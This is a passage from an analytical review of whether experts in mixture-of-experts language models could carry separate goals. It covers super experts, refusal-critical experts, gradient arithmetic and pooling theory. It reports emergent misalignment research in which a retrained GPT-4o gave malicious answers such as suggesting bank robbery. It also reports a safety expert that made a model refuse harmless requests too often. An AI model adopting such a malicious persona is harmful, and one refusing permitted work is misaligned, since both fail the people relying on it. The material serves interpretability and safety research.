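A few experts are so important that removing them damages almost everything the model does. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found three of these "super experts" among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without them, the model scored 1.4% instead of 88% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing three random experts had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten super experts lowered the average score on five difficult tests from 76% to 2%.

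These experts make the first token of a text an attention sink rather than direct the rest of the model. The router gives them exceptionally high scores on that token, and they output a vector that contains a few enormous values. The residual stream carries these values through the later layers, which creates the sink. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by about 90% in many layers, which disrupted the processing of every later token.

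Su and colleagues found the same super experts whether the text was mathematics, code or Chinese exam questions. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B answered without extended reasoning, removing them cut its score on school mathematics from 90% to 42%, while its score on easy science questions fell only from 80% to 76%. A researcher who ran only these two tests might have wrongly concluded that the super experts specialized in mathematics.

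Super experts may also help explain why pruning by frequency can fail so badly. An expert that matters mainly for the first token of each text could be selected rarely and still be indispensable. Ali and colleagues traced this method's failure in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert. Lasby and colleagues' results could have the same cause, but they didn't test for it.

### Experts that refusals depend on

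Researchers have found that refusals of harmful requests depend heavily on a small set of experts, which *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) calls safety-critical. To refuse, the model must recognize the request as harmful, carry that information forward and produce suitable words. An expert that contributed to any one of these steps could be essential to refusals, even if it did the same thing every time it ran. The finding is therefore not evidence that any of these experts wants to refuse.

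Removing such an expert can't distinguish it from one with a goal, because refusals would become less common in both cases. The test described earlier for the caution expert, which leaves the expert in place and blocks the usual refusals, would be more informative.

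## Whether experts could come to have different goals

In ordinary training, one loss trains the whole model, and no expert has a reward of its own. The way this loss updates each expert makes separate goals unlikely but not impossible.

### How one loss trains many experts

Write θᵢ for the parameters of expert i. As before, y is the sum of the selected experts' weighted outputs, and ∇L is the direction in which changing y would raise the loss fastest. For one token, a small change in the parameters changes the expert's output, the layer scales that change by the router weight gᵢ, and the later layers turn the resulting change in y into a change in the loss. Combining these steps gives

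∂L/∂θᵢ = gᵢ Jᵢᵀ ∇L

where the matrix Jᵢ contains the effect of each parameter on each number in the expert's output. Training adds up these results over all the tokens that the router sent to the expert, then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

The error signal ∇L is the same for every expert that ran on the token. In the earlier layer, two experts had weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If ∇L is (2, −1), the loss falls fastest when the layer's output moves in the direction (−2, 1). Training pushes expert 1's output by 0.73 × (−2, 1) = (−1.46, 0.73) and expert 2's by 0.27 × (−2, 1) = (−0.54, 0.27). The two pushes differ in size but not in direction. Jᵢ differs between experts, but it only determines how an expert can change its output, not which changes count as improvements. By contrast, training scored the answer of each of the competing experts of 1991 separately.

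Reinforcement learning on a finished model usually works the same way. Developers reward a whole response, and the formula spreads that reward over every expert that helped produce the response.

Experts trained on the same loss can still develop different tendencies, because each learns from different tokens. Suppose one expert mostly receives text from medical leaflets, where a warning usually follows a mention of danger, and another mostly receives thrillers, where someone usually takes the risk. Training would lead the first expert to make warnings more likely and the second to make them less likely.

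*Guided by the Experts* (2025) offers some theoretical support for this kind of division. It analyzes a "student" mixture that learns to imitate a "teacher" mixture. The student expert that happens to match a teacher expert best at the start quickly comes to match it better, while the others still match it only weakly. Different student experts therefore come to match different teacher experts, even though they train together. But the teacher already contains separate experts to copy, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary text would divide a model's experts by goal.

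Training also corrects an expert only where its output raises the loss on tokens it receives. Two experts could do equally well on all their training tokens and behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, and nothing in the formula prevents this. The gradient argument therefore makes separate goals unlikely but doesn't rule them out. They are unlikely because a goal requires more than a habit learned from one kind of text. An expert would have to learn to adapt its outputs to an outcome, and the loss doesn't particularly favor learning this in a single expert when the layers before and after it can do most of the computation.

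### Adding outputs is not negotiating

An expert's place in the model is another obstacle. It has no memory between tokens and no access to the other experts' outputs in its layer, so it can't negotiate with another expert, even though its output can counteract the other's.

Suppose a model is about to answer a request, and without two particular experts in its last layer the word "No" would have a probability of 0.20. Expert A has a router weight of 0.6 and its output would raise the score of "No" by 5 at full weight. Expert B has a weight of 0.4 and would lower the score by 5. Ignoring the model's final rescaling, their combined effect is

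0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1

Adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72. The odds of "No" rise from 0.25 to 0.68, a probability of about 0.40.

B has no way of responding to A's output here, so it would be misleading to describe this as a dispute that A narrowly won. If researchers doubled A's output, the sum would be 6 − 2 = +4 and the probability of "No" would be 0.93, but B would still contribute −2 because its input would be the same.

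Training also pushes both experts' effects on the score of "No" in the same direction. If the next word in the training text is "No", the loss falls as that score rises, at a rate of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Training then pushes A's effect up by an amount proportional to 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 and B's by an amount proportional to 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24. If another word comes next, training pushes both effects down. B may keep lowering the score of "No" because the same parameters are useful for other tokens it processes.

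Negotiation would require each expert's contribution to depend on what the others had proposed, or at least a way for one expert to block an outcome. The committee members in Wentworth's pizza example had vetoes, but experts don't, because their outputs are summed and a large enough output in one direction outweighs any given output in the other. Experts can't bid for tokens either. The router computes its scores from the hidden state before any expert in the layer runs, so a score reflects how useful the expert was on similar training tokens, not what it is about to return. An expert's output can affect routing only in later layers.

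### What combining subagents would require

Adding scores can still be a way of combining preferences. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with the highest probabilities on the outcomes it favors. For a language model at a single step, the outcomes are the possible next tokens. Several agents with distributions Pᵢ and weights βᵢ that sum to 1 combine by logarithmic pooling:

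P(o) ∝ Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so a model that adds several sets of token scores and applies a softmax pools distributions in exactly this way. The direct contributions of last-layer experts are combined like this, if we again ignore the final rescaling.

Lee and colleagues measure an agent's welfare as the logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcome that occurs. They count a group as a stable composite if every member expects to do at least as well under the pooled distribution as under its own. In the example below, two subagents have equal weights, and the last row shows a plain average for comparison.

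| | "Yes" | "No" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Second subagent | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first subagent's expected welfare rises from −0.54 under its own distribution to −0.51 under the pool, and the second's rises by the same amount. The pool shifts probability toward the outcome they both favor. Under the plain average, each would get −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that plain averaging can never benefit some members without harming others.

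They also prove that two subagents with different distributions can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the first gives "yes" a lower probability than the second does. The pooled probability lies between the two, so it is higher than the first's and lower than the second's. The first gains from the increase only if it favors "yes", giving it more than 0.5, and the second gains from the decrease only if it favors "no", giving "yes" less than 0.5. These conditions can't both hold, because the first gives "yes" the lower probability.

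The theory sets a condition for a coalition of subagents, but it can't show that a model contains one. Another of its theorems is that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into as many different subagents as desired. With two equal weights, P₁ can be almost anything, and choosing P₂(o) ∝ P(o)²/P₁(o) recovers P. Experts are therefore only one of endless possible splits, which also include neurons and arbitrary halves of an expert's output. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their components need not correspond to any circuit or persona that researchers could find in a trained model. A group can also gain from a combination while one of its members loses, so finding that a group of experts meets the condition wouldn't establish anything about each expert.

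One of their results is that if a helpful component gains weight while the model's overall distribution stays close to the original, some component that pushes the other way must also gain weight, unless other helpful components lose weight. They offer this as an account of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to have a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to elicit. The result follows from the arithmetic of keeping a sum nearly constant and doesn't require any component to respond to the others, so it isn't evidence of internal resistance.

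### A path through several layers

A group of experts in successive layers is a better candidate for having goals than a single expert. Later experts receive what earlier ones added to the residual stream, so the group can compute in several steps and respond to partial results. If the next token were routed to the same experts, attention could also bring them information from their previous run.

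Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128⁴⁸ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰¹, counting only the highest-scoring expert in each of its 48 layers. Models seem to use a small fraction of their possible paths. Apple's page for *Omni-Router*, a speech recognition method, describes related work in which tokens cluster into relatively few paths that follow linguistic function. The paths that Ye and colleagues traced for colons fit this pattern.

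A path with a linguistic function is still far from having a goal. A path that handles the colon before a list would run whether the model was helping someone or deceiving them. The experts in a path also run on other tokens as parts of other paths, and most experts have several unrelated roles. Even if a path recurred whenever a particular outcome was at stake, to have a goal it would also need its later experts to change their outputs when the earlier ones failed to bring that outcome about.

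Even if a path through the experts always appeared with a particular aim, it might only reflect that aim rather than produce it. Routers select experts from the hidden state, so if the hidden state contains information about the aim, that information could affect routing while the rest of the model produced the behavior that serves the aim.

### Models tuned to users' preferences

The closest evidence on paths and preferences comes from personalization. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tuned OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on examples that pair a question with a system message, an instruction placed before the conversation. The message describes what a group of users prefers in style, assumed background knowledge, amount of information and harmlessness. They trained the routers first, and then only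 the experts that the newly trained routers selected most often.

The researchers compared each tuned model with its original using a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one set of features. Very few features belonged almost entirely to the tuned model: 111 of 65,536 in OLMoE, 157 of 65,536 in Qwen3 and 132 of 131,072 in Mixtral. For each of these features, they identified the experts that the router selected more often when the feature was active than when it wasn't.

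One Qwen3 feature responded to words about the audience's expertise, such as "familiarity" and "advanced". A single expert in layer 25 processed 52% of the tokens on which the feature was active, about eight times the 6.25% that even routing would give. Across all the Qwen3 features, the match between features and experts scored 0.94 for distinctiveness, where 1 means that no two features share an expert. Random matching would score even higher, because two features assigned at random to 128 experts would rarely share one. Stability is more informative, because matches from different samples of text had an agreement of 0.81, which random matching wouldn't produce.

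Islam and colleagues then raised the matched experts' router scores in the original models by two standard deviations. For each of the four kinds of preference, this brought the original model's predictions closer to the tuned model's than raising random experts' scores did. Changing which experts run can therefore reproduce part of the effect of tuning.

The paper describes these results as unique routing paths for different preferences, but the boosting test can't establish this because it compared the chosen experts with random ones, not with experts matched to a different preference. If boosting the "style" experts brought the model equally close to tuned answers about harmlessness, the paths wouldn't be specific to a preference. The method is also somewhat biased toward a positive result, since tuning had changed the routers and the researchers chose the experts using the tuned models'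 routing. The researchers analyzed the features of only one layer per model, so the results provide little evidence about how experts in different layers work together.

The most important result for the question of motivation is that most features in OLMoE (85%) and Qwen3 (82%) were active mainly on the system message. These features mostly encode the requested preference. A model has to represent a request for a formal tone before it can follow it, and an expert that helps with this is processing an instruction rather than favoring formality. In Mixtral, 41% of the features were active mainly in the response, so that model may have more features related to producing the preferred kind of text.

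The descriptions of the features are also uncertain. A language model had to use them to decide which of 40 examples activated a feature, and its F1 was between 0.63 and 0.70. Half of the examples activated the feature, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The descriptions worked much better for the strongest activations, where F1 was 0.81 to 0.88.

If a tendency were part of the model itself, it would persist without the request. Researchers could test this by removing the system message, or asking for the opposite style, and checking whether the tuned model still used the same experts and leaned toward the same kind of answer.

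### A persona as a direction in the hidden state

Better evidence for something like a motivation comes from research that didn't look at experts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when OpenAI's GPT-4o learns to give bad answers in one narrow area. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make quick money. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

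The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after such training. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested each by adding its direction to the hidden state of every token in a middle layer. A feature they named "toxic persona" had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the retrained models. The test questions ranged from health to what the model would do as ruler of the world.

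This feature comes closer to a motivation than any of the experts described so far, because changing it shifts the model's behavior in a similar way across many situations. But it is a direction in the vector that all later components receive, so every expert in a later layer could respond to it, and it would not belong to any one of them. It may also be better to think of it as a character the model portrays than as a part with its own aim.

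Later work suggests that the change involves many features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) induced the same effect in four models and found that it strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-playing and bypassing restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. A persona that depends on the length of the training examples is weak evidence for a stable motivation.

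### Experts that developers train to differ

The gradient argument assumes that all experts train together on one loss. Developers can break this assumption by giving experts different data, styles or rewards.

*P-Tailor* (Dan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained 16 experts to help a language model display ten personality traits: high and low openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These experts are small sets of parameters added to the model's existing matrices, not separate feed-forward networks. The training data was about 1,000 artificial dialogues per trait. The router receives a trait label chosen by the user instead of the token's hidden state.

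An additional loss pushes different traits to use different experts. For each pair of traits, it multiplies their router weights for each expert and adds up the products. With two experts, traits that both have weights of (0.5, 0.5) contribute 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, while traits with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute 0. The loss separates the traits, but the resulting experts encode ways of talking rather than goals. An "agreeable" expert makes agreeable replies more likely whether or not they lead to agreement, and it runs because the user asked for that trait.

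Other developers train experts on different subjects and join them afterward. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made copies of one language model, trained them separately on areas such as coding and mathematics, and turned their feed-forward networks into the experts of a single model. They averaged the remaining parameters, then trained the combined model further to teach it to route each token.

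*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training so that organizations can contribute experts without sharing their data. Each contributor starts with a model trained on public text, pairs a frozen copy of its feed-forward networks with a trainable copy, and trains only the second copy and its row in the router's matrix. The experts cover news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Each expert has one network in each of the model's 32 layers, so developers deliberately built it as a path through the model, although the router can still switch between experts from layer to layer.

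These experts have much clearer roles than ordinary ones. The router tends to send mathematical text to the mathematics expert, and removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news while hardly affecting unrelated tasks. But each role is defined by a subject. The news expert learned to predict news articles, and nothing in its training favored one outcome over another in the events they describe.

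FlexOlmo also has a problem choosing between experts, which would matter even more if the experts had goals. Each added expert's row in the router is trained only against the public expert, using the added expert's own data. Suppose the router scores the public expert 1, the mathematics expert 3 and the Reddit expert 4 for a token. The mathematics and Reddit experts were never compared with each other in training, so the Reddit expert's higher score may not mean that it is the better choice. Shi and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each added expert a negative bias and, optionally, training the router further on public text. *DistMoE* (2026) argues that scores learned separately in this way aren't comparable.

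Researchers are actively working on ways to add experts to finished models. TNG Technology Consulting's *Bring Your Own Expert! Extending MoE Models with New Domain Expertise* (2026) presents a method for new subjects, and *LEGO* adds experts and steers text from the new subject toward them. *PERA* (2026) does something similar for robots. A new expert starts as a copy of an existing one and learns a new task while the rest of the control system stays frozen. It then joins eight existing experts, and the router runs the two with the highest scores. The new expert competes for selection in the sense that its score has to beat others, but the router computes the scores, and they don't depend on what the expert would achieve.

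### Experts with their own rewards

Separate rewards are more likely to give experts separate goals. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each alongside a frozen expert that preserved the original model. They also used reinforcement learning to train the mathematics and code experts, each with its own rewards for answers or programs that a computer could check. They then joined all five experts, averaged the shared parameters that had changed, and trained a new router on a small set of example responses.

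The combined model kept most of what the experts had learned. Its mathematics score was 56.2, compared with 55.8 for the separate mathematics expert and 23.6 for the original model. But reinforcement learning on mathematics worked only when the researchers also trained the shared parameters. When they trained the expert alone, its reward stayed flat. Part of what the model learned from the reward was therefore stored outside the expert, in components such as attention, which the researchers later averaged with those from the other training runs. Even with its own reward, the expert didn't come to pursue that reward independently of the rest of the model.

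The safety expert can be compared with the hypothetical caution expert, although it learned from examples instead of a reward. Adding it raised the model's score on one test of refusing harmful requests from 62.8 to 90.0. But the model's score fell from 98.8 to 88.0 on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where a low score means that the model refuses too often. The model evidently began to refuse some requests where refusing protects nobody. This looks more like a disposition to refuse than a goal of preventing harm, but the test doesn't separate the expert's effect from that of the retrained router.

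The best version of the combined model runs all five experts on every token, so the router only decides how much weight each one gets. It learned these weights by imitating example responses, without using the experts' earlier rewards. There is also little reason for the mathematics and code experts to conflict, because their rewards applied to different problems.

Older work on reinforcement learning offers a clearer model of what conflicting parts would look like. In Mark Humphrys's W-learning, a method from the 1990s, each module learns from its own reward how valuable each action is. The module that would lose the most if another module chose the action gets to choose it. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues used a simpler rule, which gave each module a different bodily need to satisfy and added up the modules' values for each action. The two rules can lead to different actions. If one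 module would lose 5 by turning right and two others would each lose 3 by turning left, W-learning turns left, but adding up the values favors turning right.

These modules have goals in a sense that ordinary experts don't. Each one estimates the consequences of actions for its own reward, and if its preferred action stops working, further learning lowers its estimate of that action's value. The modules can also conflict, because an action that increases one module's reward can reduce another's. Choosing between them still requires their rewards to be on a common scale. Multiplying one module's rewards by ten would get its preferred action chosen far more often, which is a version of the problem with FlexOlmo's router scores.

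The table compares these systems on the five checks for a subagent. "Untested" means that the published experiments don't settle the matter.

| | What differs between the parts | Who or what arbitrates | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Tailor | Style of dialogue | The user, by choosing a trait | Selection by aim only because the user supplies the label; consistent style but not outcome; adaptation and conflict untested |
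| Branch-Train-MiX | Subject of the training text | A router trained after joining | Probably a coherent role; the rest untested |
| FlexOlmo | Subject of the training text | Router rows learned separately | A coherent, broad role; selection follows subject; the rest untested |
| Morrison and colleagues' model | Training text, plus rewards for mathematics and code | A router trained to imitate example responses | A coherent role; perhaps a consistent outcome; adaptation and conflict untested |
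| Modules with their own rewards | Reward | A rule that compares or adds the modules' values | All five in principle, if the modules keep learning |

### When routing would carry motivations

Routing would switch the model between motivations if the choice of experts determined which outcomes the model favored. The experts, or groups of them, would have to favor different outcomes in the same situations. Training them on different subjects doesn't achieve this, but training them with conflicting rewards on the same tasks might. The hidden state would also have to contain information about the situation or the aim in a form the router can use. The selection would have to stay fairly stable while the model worked toward the outcome, because a tendency that changed with every word couldn't guide a whole response. Finally, the difference would have to be in the experts rather than in the attention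 layers or other shared parts. A system that met these conditions would have motivations in the minimal sense, but its experts would count as subagents only if they also adapted when their usual methods failed.

Researchers could test an existing model by starting from a direction like the toxic persona. As a quick first check, they could multiply the direction d by a router's matrix W. The result, Wd, is how much adding d changes the router's score for each expert. If every score changes by the same amount, the direction can't directly affect which experts are selected in that layer.

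If some routers do respond, the main experiment would separate the direction's effect through routing from its other effects. Suppose that adding the direction raises the share of malicious answers from 2% to 30%. The researchers would add it again while holding the routing fixed. They could run an unmodified copy of the model on the same text and use its expert selections and router weights at every token. If the share stayed near 30%, the tendency would come from the hidden state, and the change in routing would be a side effect. If it fell to 5%, most of the effect would depend on which experts ran. The reverse test would leave the direction out and impose only the changed routing.

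A system with known goals would make a good comparison. Researchers could freeze all the shared parameters and train two groups of experts to book travel from the same requests, rewarding one group for low prices and the other for short journeys. If the experts couldn't learn this way, as happened with mathematics, that would suggest that motivations don't fit inside experts. If they did learn, the researchers could force each group to run on new requests and remove the option it usually picks, for example by making the cheapest airline unavailable. A group that favors low prices should help the model find the next cheapest journey, even when it involves a train or a website that never appeared in training. Repeating the test with random groups of the same size would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model. The researchers could then let the router choose experts again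 and check whether "find me a way to Rome" uses different groups for a traveler who is short of money and one who is short of time.
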